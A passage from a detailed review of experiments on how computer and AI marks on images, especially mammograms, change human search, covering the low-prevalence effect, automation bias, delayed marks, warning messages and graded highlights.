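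*Salient distractors influence information accrual rather than quitting threshold in visual search* (Becker, Moher and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation, based on a standard model of decisions. In this model, people gather evidence in small steps until it reaches a boundary for either "present" or "absent". Each ordinary line they inspect moves them slightly towards "absent". In the simulation, the boundary was 100 units away, and each step took 25 milliseconds and moved the total by two units on average. Without a target, the simulated searcher would typically give up after about 50 steps, or 1.25 seconds. A bright object that is plainly not the target pushes the total towards "absent" early on. A push of ten units would end the search five steps, or an eighth of a second, sooner, leaving less time to find a target.

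The model predicts the opposite effect when the bright object resembles the target. When Becker and colleagues made the red line vertical, like the target, people took longer to answer "absent". They also missed fewer targets in the first experiment, but not in the second. In *A shared feature between the salient distractor and target*, Peng, He and colleagues (2025) likewise found that people quit searching later rather than earlier when the bright object shared a feature with the target.

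False marks on X-rays usually surround something that does resemble a tumour, so results from irrelevant red lines may not apply to them. Such marks might prolong the search. But the circled Ls in Moher's experiment also looked much like Ts, and people with reliable circles still gave up sooner. The reliability of CAD marks therefore probably contributes more to early quitting than their brightness does.

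### Equal times and unequal searches

Drew's response times do not rule out early quitting. Some of the displays had several circles, and the time people spent checking them could have hidden a shorter search of everything else. Something similar happened in a study of chest CT scans, which show the body as a stack of thin slices. *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kevin Berbaum's group added an obvious nodule to half of the scans. Readers spent nine seconds longer on the slices with the nodule and 12 seconds less on the rest, and their total time did not change significantly.

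The two explanations have different implications for practice, but they are hard to separate in such cases because extra attention to one place and a shorter search elsewhere can be the same event. Drew suggested to Ridley that radiologists should see the marks only after a thorough first reading. This would stop the marks from drawing attention away during that reading, but it might do less about the general habit in Moher's experiment, since radiologists who expect marks may skim the first time, as Nishikawa pointed out.

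### Finding one target and missing the next

*Satisfaction of search* is the tendency to miss a second target after finding a first. According to *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, it can account for up to a third of certain kinds of radiology error. It cannot explain Drew's or Moher's results, because their displays never contained more than one T. But a patient can have several tumours, and a radiologist who finds the one in the box may then overlook another.

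The name comes from a 1960s theory that finding one abnormality satisfies radiologists, who then stop looking. In an early test, Berbaum's group found that radiologists spent as long on chest X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* treats the theory as refuted by such work. Researchers have proposed instead that finding a target primes people to look for similar ones, or that keeping the first target in mind leaves less attention for the second. Experiments support both explanations, though neither accounts for all of the misses.

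Hollingworth and colleagues' recent results suggest that people miss hard targets partly because they stop searching early after finding an easy one. They hid faint, see-through faces in photographs of forests and asked 60 people without medical training to find them all. Each photograph in the main comparison had an easy face, a hard face or both. People found the hard face 58% of the time when it was alone and 48% when the easy face was also there. When they missed the hard face, they searched for 16.5 seconds if it was the only face and 12.8 seconds if they had found the easy one. People who searched longer after finding an easy face also tended to have a smaller drop in how often they found the hard one.

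Eighteen radiologists who did a shorter version found 69% of the hard faces when they appeared alone and 50% when they appeared alongside an easy one. The radiologists spent about 32 seconds on a photograph when they missed a hard face that was alone, but about 21 seconds, including the time taken to report the easy face, when they found the easy face and missed the hard one. The sample was less than half the size the researchers wanted. The researchers had also asked participants to average no more than 30 seconds per photograph, which may have encouraged them to move on.

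A box around a tumour could make it as easy to find as the easy face. The circles on the X-rays in Krupinski's experiment did not cause satisfaction of search, but the residents did not take a second look that the circles could have cut short.

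## Highlights when targets are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*, where *prevalence* means the share of cases that contain a target. Targets are much rarer in breast screening than in most experiments on highlights, and few baggage screeners will ever see a real bomb. The experiments may therefore mislead us about how highlights affect such searches.

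Jeremy Wolfe's group showed the effect in 2005 by having people look for tools in grey pictures of overlapping, see-through objects. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

### Why people miss rare targets

When targets are rare, people give up sooner and want more evidence before they say that a target is present. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, gives both changes as the usual explanation for the low-prevalence effect and notes that false alarms typically fall along with hits. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, cite eye-tracking evidence that most people who missed a rare target had stopped searching before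 their eyes reached it.

Both changes make sense for a searcher who only wants to make as few mistakes as possible. If half of the images contain a target, a searcher with a d′ of 2 makes the fewest mistakes by missing 16% of the targets and raising a false alarm on 16% of the clear images. If one image in a hundred contains a target, the same searcher makes the fewest mistakes by missing about 90% of the targets, because even a low false-alarm rate on the many clear images would produce more mistakes than the missed targets do. Wolfe's participants did not miss nearly that many. In screening, a missed cancer is much worse than a false alarm, so minimizing the number of mistakes is a bad policy.

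Some of the misses are only slips. A person who has pressed "absent" dozens of times in a row may press it again before noticing the target. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their last answer, and people then missed rare targets much less often. In later experiments, corrections removed only part of the effect. In one by Kunar and colleagues, 24 people without medical training looked for a particular cancer that the researchers had pasted into normal mammograms. When 2% of the mammograms contained the cancer, people missed it 18.5% of the time, or 10.2% after corrections. When half of the mammograms contained it, they missed it 0.7% of the time after corrections.

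Radiologists also miss a larger share of cancers when cancers are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a session where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

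David Gur's group had found in 2003 that prevalence made little difference to radiologists' AUC in a laboratory. The two results are compatible because one thing rarity changes is how much evidence readers want before they say "yes", and the AUC does not depend on that.

### Boxes on rare cancers

Highlights might counter the low-prevalence effect by drawing attention to targets that people would otherwise overlook. They might also make it worse by giving people another reason to stop searching an image that has no highlights.

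Kunar and colleagues tested this with another 24 people, who looked for the same cancer while a red box appeared on some of the mammograms. Of every 100 mammograms with a cancer, 60 had a box around it, 20 had a box somewhere else and 20 had no box. About a quarter of the clear mammograms also had a box. Each person searched 200 mammograms at 50% prevalence and 5,000 at 2%. The last row of the table shows the results for the earlier group, who worked without boxes.

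| Cancers | Missed at 50% prevalence | Missed at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a box | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Outside a misplaced box | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| On a mammogram with no box | 1.7% | 25.8% |
| Group without marks | 0.7% | 10.2% |

People missed more of every kind of cancer when cancers were rare, but the miss rate rose by about 5 percentage points for boxed cancers and 24 points for cancers on mammograms with no box. The boxes weakened the low-prevalence effect for cancers they marked correctly but strengthened it on mammograms with no box. The difference between 25.8% and 10.2% is statistically significant, but the figure for misplaced boxes is too close to 10.2% to rule out chance.

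When cancers were rare, about one in 16 mammograms with a box contained a cancer, compared with one in 190 without a box, so the people using the boxes had good reason to be less suspicious of a mammogram without one. They dismissed clear mammograms without a box in 0.67 seconds on average, while the group without marks took 0.93 seconds. Some of that speed may have come from practice, since the people using the boxes had seen five times as many mammograms.

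Overall, people with the boxes missed about 11.5% of the rare cancers, slightly more than people without them, so a detector that correctly marked 60% of the cancers brought no benefit. If the miss rates in the table stayed the same, the detector would have had to mark about 69% of the cancers to break even, compared with 61% of the letters in Drew's 2012 experiment.

False alarms stayed below 3% in this experiment, probably because people knew exactly what the cancer looked like. Kunar and colleagues then made the task more realistic by using four different cancers and four harmless lumps. One group of 24 people searched without marks and another with boxes. The table shows their results when 2% of the mammograms contained a cancer and another 2% a harmless lump. The false alarm rates are for clear mammograms with the same marking, and the last column gives d′ calculated from the group averages.

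| Cancers | Missed | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group without marks | 20% | 13% | 2.0 |
| Inside a box | 3% | 47% | 2.0 |
| Outside a misplaced box | 24% | 47% | 0.8 |
| On a mammogram with no box | 16% | 32% | 1.4 |

People missed very few of the boxed cancers, but they also reported a lump on almost half of the clear mammograms with a box. Their d′ for boxed cancers was the same as that of people who saw no boxes, so a correct box seems mainly to have made them more willing to say "yes". For unboxed cancers, their d′ was lower than that of people who saw no boxes. Overall, people with boxes missed about 10% of the cancers instead of 20%, but raised false alarms on 36% of the clear mammograms instead of 13%.

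Misplaced boxes also affected how people judged the cancers they did report. People called 60% of these cancerous when they were outside a misplaced box, compared with 74% on mammograms with no box. Kunar and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed a lump outside the box was harmless.

In this harder task, people with boxes missed about the same share of cancers at 50% prevalence as at 2%. To check whether they had carried over habits from the long runs of clear mammograms, the researchers gave another 24 people only the 50% version. This group's miss rate was not significantly lower than the earlier group's at 2%, but its false alarm rate on boxed mammograms was 11%, compared with 46% for the earlier group on the 50% version. The long runs may have changed the earlier group's behaviour, or the two groups may have differed to begin with. Comparisons between groups of this size are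 rough, including those in both tables.

*Worse in real life* (Drew, Guthrie and Reback, 2020) provides better evidence that rarity makes the harm worse. The researchers tracked people's eyes as they searched for a T among Ls, with and without simulated marks. Ts were either common or present in only 10% of the displays. Hard highlights made people more likely to miss unmarked Ts, especially when Ts were rare.

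### Marks that people have to ask for

In a second experiment, Drew and colleagues kept the software's findings hidden until the searcher selected a suspicious place. AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* reports that the 31 new participants did slightly better with this system than without it when Ts were rare, but not when they were common. They were no worse at finding the Ts the software missed.

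A mark that stays hidden until someone selects a place cannot draw attention away from the rest of the image, but it can only help people decide about places they have already noticed. It therefore does little to reduce the search errors, or overlooked targets, that make up a large part of the low-prevalence effect. Drew and colleagues also compared each system only with unaided search, not with the other system.

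At the University of Warwick, Kunar compared boxes shown immediately with boxes available on request. In the on-request version, people searched, gave an answer and could then ask to see any box. In the analysis, 19 people searched 1,000 mammograms under each arrangement, and a tenth of the mammograms contained a cancer. As before, the boxes correctly marked 60% of the cancers.

They asked to see the boxes on only 34% of the mammograms, and not significantly more often when there was a cancer. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared immediately, but raised false alarms on 17% of the clear mammograms instead of 30%. Seeing fewer boxes probably explains most of this difference. On the mammograms where they asked, false boxes caused more false alarms than when the boxes appeared immediately.

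Some participants were not trying very hard. Kunar discarded 14% of answers because they fell outside the time limits, and many of these came within a fifth of a second. Drew's participants earned points for good results, which may have encouraged them to use the software more. But Kunar also cites a study in which radiologists made limited use of marks they had to request, and software that people seldom consult cannot replace a second reader.

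### Marks shown after a first search

Kunar's second experiment gave its 20 participants no choice. They searched each mammogram and gave an answer, then saw any boxes and gave a final answer. They missed 21% of the cancers, compared with 29% when the boxes appeared from the start, without raising more false alarms. Kunar concluded that clinics should by default show marks only after an initial search, the order the FDA already required.

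The result is weaker than it looks because the improvement came mainly from mammograms with a cancer and a misplaced box, and participants never had to indicate where the cancer was. Anyone who first answered "absent", then saw a box on healthy tissue and switched to "present" received credit for finding a cancer that was elsewhere in the image. Kunar thinks something like this happened, because people spent only half a second on the second look, versus 1.25 seconds on the first. They seem to have trusted that the software had found something, without searching again.

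Showing the boxes later also made people miss more of the correctly boxed cancers, 11% compared with 6% when the boxes appeared immediately, perhaps because they were reluctant to change an answer they had already given. Misses still fell by eight percentage points overall, so the miss rate for the other cancers must have fallen by roughly 15 to 28 points, depending on how Kunar averaged the three kinds. The increase in missed boxed cancers matters more with a better detector. If both changes stayed the same, showing the boxes later would increase total misses once the detector correctly boxed more than about 75% to 85% of the cancers.

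Another possible problem is the *safety-net effect*, in which people search carelessly the first time because they know marks will follow. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, tested for it with 52 non-experts. Each searched 100 artificial images for clusters of tiny bright specks like those on mammograms, once with marks to follow and once without. The researchers tracked the eye movements of 48 participants.

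When people knew that marks would follow, they examined significantly less of the image in their first search, as Nishikawa had suspected of radiologists. They still found more of the marked clusters than they did without marks, and were not significantly worse at finding unmarked ones. The areas they skipped may have been ones where a cluster would have been obvious anyway, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest loss.

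Kunar took the lower miss rate at Warwick as evidence against a safety-net effect. But that experiment compared two ways of showing marks and did not test anyone who expected no marks. People who expect marks to appear later may search less carefully because of this, yet still miss fewer targets than people who see the marks at once.

### Warnings and messages

Training radiologists to expect mistakes would be cheaper than redesigning the software. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, cite earlier work at Warwick in which people relied less on the marks after learning that the software was fallible. That work had three experiments with 40 people each. In the first, half the participants read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers, and the other half read that incorrect boxes were likely to make them miss one. This mild warning made no measurable difference.

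The second experiment used more strongly worded instructions. One group was told that the boxes accurately predicted where the cancer was and was asked to use them. The other group was told that the boxes were often wrong and that they should ignore them. The warned group missed fewer of the cancers outside misplaced boxes and raised fewer false alarms on boxed mammograms. They found about as many of the correctly boxed cancers as the other group did, so they had not managed to ignore the boxes.

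Half of the mammograms in that experiment contained a cancer, but only a tenth did in the third experiment, whose conditions were closest to screening. There, the strong warning reduced false alarms but not misses, which are the more serious problem. In both experiments, the comparison group had been encouraged to trust the boxes, so some of the warning's benefit may have come from avoiding that encouragement. Few hospitals would adopt such a warning, because it tells radiologists not to use software the hospital has bought.

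Patterson and Kunar instead replaced the software's box with a message beside the mammogram, so that nothing on the image itself would attract attention. 152 people without medical training, split into four groups, each searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. The software gave a positive message for 20 of the 30 cancers and for 90 of the 270 clear mammograms.

Two groups saw the positive message "Cancer Present", and the other two saw "Cancer Likely". In each pair, one group saw no message on the remaining mammograms, and the other saw "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

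People still relied too much on the software, even without a bright box to draw their attention. Positive messages led to more false alarms in all four groups, and in most groups people missed more cancers when the message was negative or missing. The gap in misses between cancers with and without a positive message was wider when every mammogram had a message, which suggests that people find an explicit negative message more reassuring than no message.

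The group that saw "Cancer Present" on some mammograms and nothing on the others missed the fewest cancers and raised no more false alarms than the other groups. Patterson and Kunar recommend trying this design in clinics. The evidence for leaving the other mammograms unmarked is stronger than the evidence for the word "present". Averaged over all the mammograms, the choice between "present" and "likely" had no significant effect on misses. One of the "likely" groups also missed more cancers with a positive message than without one, which the researchers could not explain.

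"Cancer Present" was also false for 90 of the 110 mammograms where it appeared. Even "Cancer Likely" was an exaggeration, because only 18% of those mammograms contained a cancer. Participants did not know these figures. A radiologist who saw the message every day would probably learn to discount it, so the advantage of the stronger wording might not last. Neither message gave the probability of a cancer, as a confidence score could.

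### From students to radiologists

Kunar and colleagues at Warwick tested these remedies on untrained volunteers rather than radiologists because experiments on rare targets need so many images. At a prevalence of 2%, a participant has to search 5,000 mammograms to encounter 100 cancers, and few radiologists have the time.

The volunteers' task differed from a radiologist's in ways that could exaggerate over-reliance. They looked at a single image for about a second, learned to recognise only a few cancers and harmed nobody if they missed one. Radiologists often spend a minute or two on a woman's mammograms and can compare several views with those from earlier years. Patterson and Kunar also cite evidence that experienced radiologists use marks less than inexperienced ones.

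Professionals show the same general pattern. In British and American experiments that tested the same film readers with and without marks, the marks made them miss about 4 to 7 percentage points more of the unmarked cancers. Zheng's 2004 comparison also found losses outside the marked areas. In Kunar's first experiment with boxes, the loss on mammograms with no box was about 16 points. That figure is probably too high for radiologists, but the professional figures may be too low for ordinary screening, where cancers are much rarer. If rarity increases the harm for radiologists as it did for Drew's participants, the true loss in screening could lie between these figures.

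Real tumours can also be partly hidden by healthy tissue. Manavalan, Lee and Vilares (2026), in *The influence of visibility and prevalence rate on visual search*, point out that research on the low-prevalence effect has mostly used fully visible targets. The cancers at Warwick were easy to recognise once someone looked at them, so most misses probably happened because people didn't look at them or answered too quickly. Radiologists make more decision errors, which a more careful first search would not prevent.

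Showing the marks after a first search is the easiest of the three remedies to adopt, since many clinics already do this. How well it works depends on how carefully radiologists search before the marks appear. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026) notes that few studies have measured how computer marks change the way radiologists search.

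## AI marks on mammograms and the cancers they leave out

AI programs for mammograms can be far more selective than older CAD software, which put at least one mark on 78% of the examinations that Schwartz and colleagues timed in Texas. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), a newer program, Lunit INSIGHT, flagged the mammograms of only 4% of 379 healthy Swedish women. With so few false alarms, readers have less reason to distrust the software. But in recent experiments, experienced readers missed many cancers that the AI left unmarked, including some they had found when working alone.

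### Fourteen cancers that the AI missed

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from the British screening programme judge the same 60 mammograms twice while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. They worked alone the first time and, six weeks later, with the AI system Lunit, which marked any region it scored at least 10 out of 100. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was often wrong. It correctly marked 26 cancers, missed 14, raised false alarms on 14 healthy women and correctly cleared six.

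The readers' median sensitivity for the 14 cancers the AI missed fell from 71% when they worked alone to 39% when they used the AI. For the typical reader, that meant recalling five or six of these women instead of ten. The drop of 32 percentage points is larger than the 25-point drop in Alberdi and colleagues' 2004 experiment.

Readers' median specificity on those 14 healthy women rose from 21% to 39% with the AI, whereas automation bias would predict a fall, since the AI had falsely marked something on each of them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman's mammogram with three marks, scoring 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers recalled her when working alone, but only two did with the AI. A score of 35 may have reassured readers who had already noticed the spot, which a plain box could not have done.

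Readers recalled fewer women in both groups, by 18 points for the false alarms and 32 for the missed cancers. This suggests that they had become less willing to recall anyone, as in the 2004 experiment. If that general reluctance accounts for 18 points in both groups, the missing marks account for the other 14 points for the missed cancers. This split is rough. If low scores caused some of the fall for the false alarms, the missing marks account for more than 14 points.

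Every reader read the images without the AI first, so the effect of the AI cannot be separated from anything else that changed over the six weeks. Memory is an unlikely explanation, since remembering a case should have helped readers find its cancer. But they may have been less careful with images they had already judged. Having half of the readers start with the AI would have dealt with this problem.

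The choice of cases also limits what the study can show. The AI missed 35% of the cancers in this set, which was chosen to show how readers respond when the AI misses a cancer, not how often that happens. Readers who noticed its many errors may have relied on it less than they would at work. However, two-thirds of the women had cancer, and readers who expect many cancers recall women more readily. In ordinary screening, they would probably have found fewer of these 14 cancers without the AI, so using it could not have lowered that number by as much.

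### Small changes in where readers looked

Readers' eye movements changed much less than their recall decisions. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations a second with the AI and 0.47 without it, or about one fewer in a 30-second reading. Such a small drop can hardly explain why, with the AI, they missed almost half the cancers they had found alone. The fixation rate is an average over the whole case, so it can't show whether readers skipped the cancer or looked at it and judged it harmless.

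Some fixations were also slightly shorter with the AI, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. AuntMinnie links the shorter fixations to the missed cancers, but in their abstract Taib and colleagues link them to the false alarms. They do the same in the full paper, where they describe a "quicker, more superficial review" of false marks (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*).

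Taib's group also reports that readers' gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. This is puzzling, because a mammogram without marks looks the same whether the AI has missed a cancer or correctly found nothing. If the lack of marks made readers search less, they should also have searched less when the AI correctly cleared healthy women. There were only six such women, probably too few to show this change.

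The researchers advise developers to choose thresholds that leave fewer cancers unmarked without adding marks, because marks slow readers down. The median reading took 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more. Lowering the threshold, which was already as low as 10 out of 100, would mark more cancers but also add marks, so meeting both aims would take a better detector.

### Doubtful findings that readers dropped

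Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had earlier tested the same software on a much larger set, and their results give a better idea of how readers come to miss a cancer they once found. Two of three Swedish breast radiologists read each of 758 mammograms, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years. Two of the three then discussed any mammogram that either reader had flagged. They worked first without the AI and then, six weeks later, with its scores and marks, so the order was again fixed. The table also shows the original decisions from ordinary screening, and its last column gives d′ calculated from the case counts.

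| Who decided | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists in the original screening | 61% | 98% | 2.4 |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% | 1.3 |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% | 1.8 |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% | 2.2 |

With the AI, the radiologists' sensitivity and specificity both moved towards the AI's own. They missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed without it, but they also correctly cleared 71 more healthy women. Their d′ rose, so they were better at telling cancers from healthy tissue as well as less willing to recall women. There had been no such improvement with the older marks in Fenton's clinics. The AI alone had a higher d′ than the radiologists who used it. The original radiologists had the highest, but they knew about earlier biopsies and any symptoms the women had reported, which the study radiologists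 and the AI did not.

Before the discussions, individual readers changed 168 verdicts from positive to negative after seeing the AI's output, and six from negative to positive. Of the 168, 111 correctly cleared a healthy woman and 57 wrongly cleared a woman with cancer. In all but seven, the reader had originally rated the finding 3 on a five-point scale of suspicion. Readers were more likely to change their minds about subtle signs than obvious ones. The first reader dropped 29% of the cases with distorted tissue but 8% of those with calcium specks.

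These figures suggest that readers deferred to the AI when in doubt, which would make many of the new misses decision errors. But average reading time per mammogram also fell from 21 to 13 seconds, so readers may have searched less too.

The AI failed to flag 118 of the cancers. If these included all 39 newly missed cancers, the radiologists lost 33% of the cancers the AI had not flagged, about the same as the 32-point loss in Taib's experiment. The true loss was probably smaller, because radiologists change their verdicts on some cases whenever they reread them.

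### Higher accuracy with a narrower search

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) found that AI improved radiologists' accuracy. Twelve screening radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them cancer cases, both with and without the AI program Transpara.

| Average per reading | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
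| AUC | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Share of the breast looked at | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s |
| Reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s |

The changes in sensitivity, specificity and reading time could each be due to chance, but the other three are statistically significant. The researchers counted part of the breast as looked at if it lay within 2.5 degrees of a fixation. By this measure, the radiologists looked at only about a ninth of the breast even without the AI. They must have either judged the rest with their peripheral vision or not judged it at all.

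In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Jessie Gommers suggests that low AI scores reassured the radiologists and helped them move quickly through clearly normal cases. High scores made them look again. Reassurance would be dangerous if a cancer had a low score, but the AI, Transpara, gave few of these cancers low scores. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* quotes an editorial by Jeremy Wolfe, who points out that the AI alone outperformed the radiologists using it. At one possible threshold, it would have flagged every cancer and only half of the healthy women. Wolfe concluded that the radiologists could have trusted this AI more.

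Highlights do not always narrow the search. In the chest X-ray experiment in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, readers who saw boxes from the start found lesions sooner and looked at them longer, but they also looked at more of the lungs and took more time overall. This was a pilot study. Boxes in several parts of the lungs may have led readers to look at areas they would otherwise have skipped.

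### How often the AI misses a cancer

Gommers' radiologists had an AI that gave nearly all the cancers high scores, while Taib's main result comes only from cancers that the AI missed. Both can be right, because the overall effect depends on *m*, the share of cancers that the AI marks:

change in sensitivity = *m* × gain on marked cancers − (1 − *m*) × loss on unmarked cancers

The table uses Taib's loss of 32 points and assumes that readers gain 8 points on marked cancers. The first row uses the share of cancers that the AI marked in Taib's set. The second row uses a 14% miss rate, which *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* cites from a 2025 study of invasive cancers.

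| Cancers marked | Points gained on marked cancers | Points lost on unmarked cancers | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 5.2 | 11.2 | −6.0 |
| 86% | 6.9 | 4.5 | +2.4 |
| 95% | 7.6 | 1.6 | +6.0 |

On these assumptions, the AI must mark 80% of cancers to break even. The calculation would be too optimistic if readers relaxed further as the AI improved, as people did in Moher's letter search when the circles became more reliable. But if the AI marked 95% of cancers and each mark raised the chance of finding the cancer by 8 percentage points, a reader who missed every unmarked cancer would still find more cancers overall than without the AI.

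The gain on marked cancers matters just as much. Skilled readers may gain less than 8 points because they already find most of the cancers that the AI marks. In Taplin's experiment with older software, they gained only 0.4 points. If the gain were 1 point, a loss of 19 points on unmarked cancers would cancel it even if the AI marked 95% of cancers. Even a very accurate AI can therefore do harm if it marks the same cancers its users already see.

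A good detector can also get worse after clinics start to trust it. Hall quotes an editorial on Taib's study by Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna, who warns that updates to the AI or the mammography machine could change the AI's performance without experienced radiologists noticing. If the share of cancers marked fell from 95% to 65%, the AI's effect would change from a benefit (the table's last row) to a loss (the first row). Clauser recommends that each hospital regularly test its software on a separate set of cases representative of its patients.

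### Wrong ratings instead of missing marks

Earlier evidence of automation bias with AI involved wrong ratings rather than missing marks. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding is. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

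| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These falls are large, but they measure something different from Taib's. The radiologists received a specific wrong answer, and accepting it would be a commission error. The experiment did not test whether they would overlook a tumour because the AI had left it unmarked. A change of category also matters less than a missed cancer if the woman would receive the same care either way. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, adds that the system was simulated, so the figures cannot be applied directly to clinics using real software.

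A later experiment in Milan tested whether the timing of the advice matters. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, by Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, with AI, and with AI plus heat maps showing which parts of the image had most influenced the AI's rating. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the researchers secretly changed 30% of the AI's ratings by one category, giving each radiologist 60 wrong ratings, or 360 in all.

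Radiologists saw half of the AI's wrong ratings before making a decision, and they followed 65 of these 180 (36%). They saw the other half after reaching an initial verdict, and in 61 of these 180 cases (34%) they changed a correct verdict to match the AI's wrong one. An unaided first reading therefore offered little protection against bad advice. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the first includes some radiologists who would have made the same mistake without the AI, while the second counts only those who were initially correct. The experiment tested ratings rather than location marks, so it does not rule out a benefit from searching the image before any marks appear.

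With heat maps, both rates fell by about half, to 18% and 17%. But the radiologists used the heat maps in the last of the three sessions, after they had already seen the cases twice, so practice may have contributed. Pesapane, who led the study, warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heat map shows where the AI found something but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

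Another possible remedy is to show how far the AI's verdict can be trusted. At the Radiological Society of North America's 2026 conference, researchers presented a system that does this for each mammogram. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports a sensitivity of 93% with the system. This figure does not show that readers are better at overruling the AI when it is wrong.

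### Second readers who overruled the AI

Readers do not simply defer to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a French experiment from 2026, four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women. The first reader was an AI program for half of the cases and one of five radiologists for the other half. The second reader saw the first reader's boxes and made the final decision, unlike in the trials where AI replaces one of two independent readers. The AI's boxes looked the same as the radiologists' boxes, and the researchers revealed who had drawn them in only half of the cases.

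The odds that the second reader would correct a wrong first opinion were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Second readers also corrected more of the first reader's errors when they knew who had made them (19.1%) than when they didn't (13.6%).

The AI's mistakes may have been easier to recognise. Second readers corrected 63% of its false alarms on large calcium deposits, which are usually harmless, but only 21% of those on benign masses. They had also read a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes, which may have made them more sceptical than a typical user.

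Most of the extra corrections were of false alarms, so the experiment provides little evidence about cancers that the AI leaves unmarked. Across AI and human first readers together, second readers corrected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but found only 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%). Their scepticism also did some harm, because they dismissed 13 correctly marked cancers, all marked by the AI rather than by a human first reader.

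Closer scrutiny of the AI did not improve decisions overall. Final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%), mainly because the AI raised more false alarms than the second readers could correct.

### General radiologists with AI

AI may help most when readers are not specialists. In July 2026, *Radiology* published a study of American screening by Matthew McCabe and colleagues. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports that 60 general radiologists found 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations with AI, up from 3.76 before. Thirty-five breast specialists found 4.76 with AI, which was not a significant increase.

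The general radiologists' recall rate rose from 9.06% to 10.40%. On these figures, there were about 11 extra recalls for each extra cancer found, compared with 19 in Freer and Ulissey's clinic and 157 in Fenton's 2007 estimate. The study was far larger than any of the reader experiments, with more than 577,000 mammograms from 109 sites (Axente, 2026, *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients*). Axente and McCabe both work for DeepHealth, which sells the software.

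Pesapane argues that the human reader, not the algorithm, explains why McCabe's and Taib's studies got opposite results. The choice of cases explains at least as much of the difference, because Taib's main result covers only cancers that the AI missed, whereas McCabe's detection rate covers every cancer found, most of which the AI had probably marked.

Nishikawa's objection to before-and-after studies could also apply here, but in the AI's favour, because part of the increase may be the temporary rise that follows the introduction of better software.

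A breast specialist also began reviewing cases in which the AI considered the mammogram suspicious but the radiologist did not recall the woman, so the marks were not the only change. This review could catch cancers that the AI had marked and the radiologist had dismissed, like the 13 in the French experiment, but not cancers that the AI had missed, because only cases the AI considered suspicious went to the specialist. McCabe and colleagues had no data on missed cancers or on those found between screenings, so they could not tell whether the radiologists had become worse at finding the cancers that the AI left unmarked.

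## Graded highlights compared with all-or-none highlights

Most of the remedies tested at Warwick changed when people saw the highlights or what they believed about them, but Kneusel and Mozer proposed changing the highlights themselves. They expected soft, or graded, highlights to ease both distrust and over-reliance. People could learn to trust an imperfect detector if its highlights were strong where it was usually right and weak where it was often wrong. A graded highlight would also draw attention to a place without marking it as definitely a target or not, so people could combine it with their own ideas about where a target might be.

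The argument about trust assumes that the scores are *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the places scoring 0.7 are targets.

### Turning scores into lightness and colour

In their first four experiments, Kneusel and Mozer had people search for 2s in grids of handwritten digits on a pale blue background. A simulated detector gave each digit a score between 0 and 1, and the digit's lightness was one minus its score. A digit scoring 0.9 was nearly black and stood out, while one scoring 0.1 was barely visible against the background.

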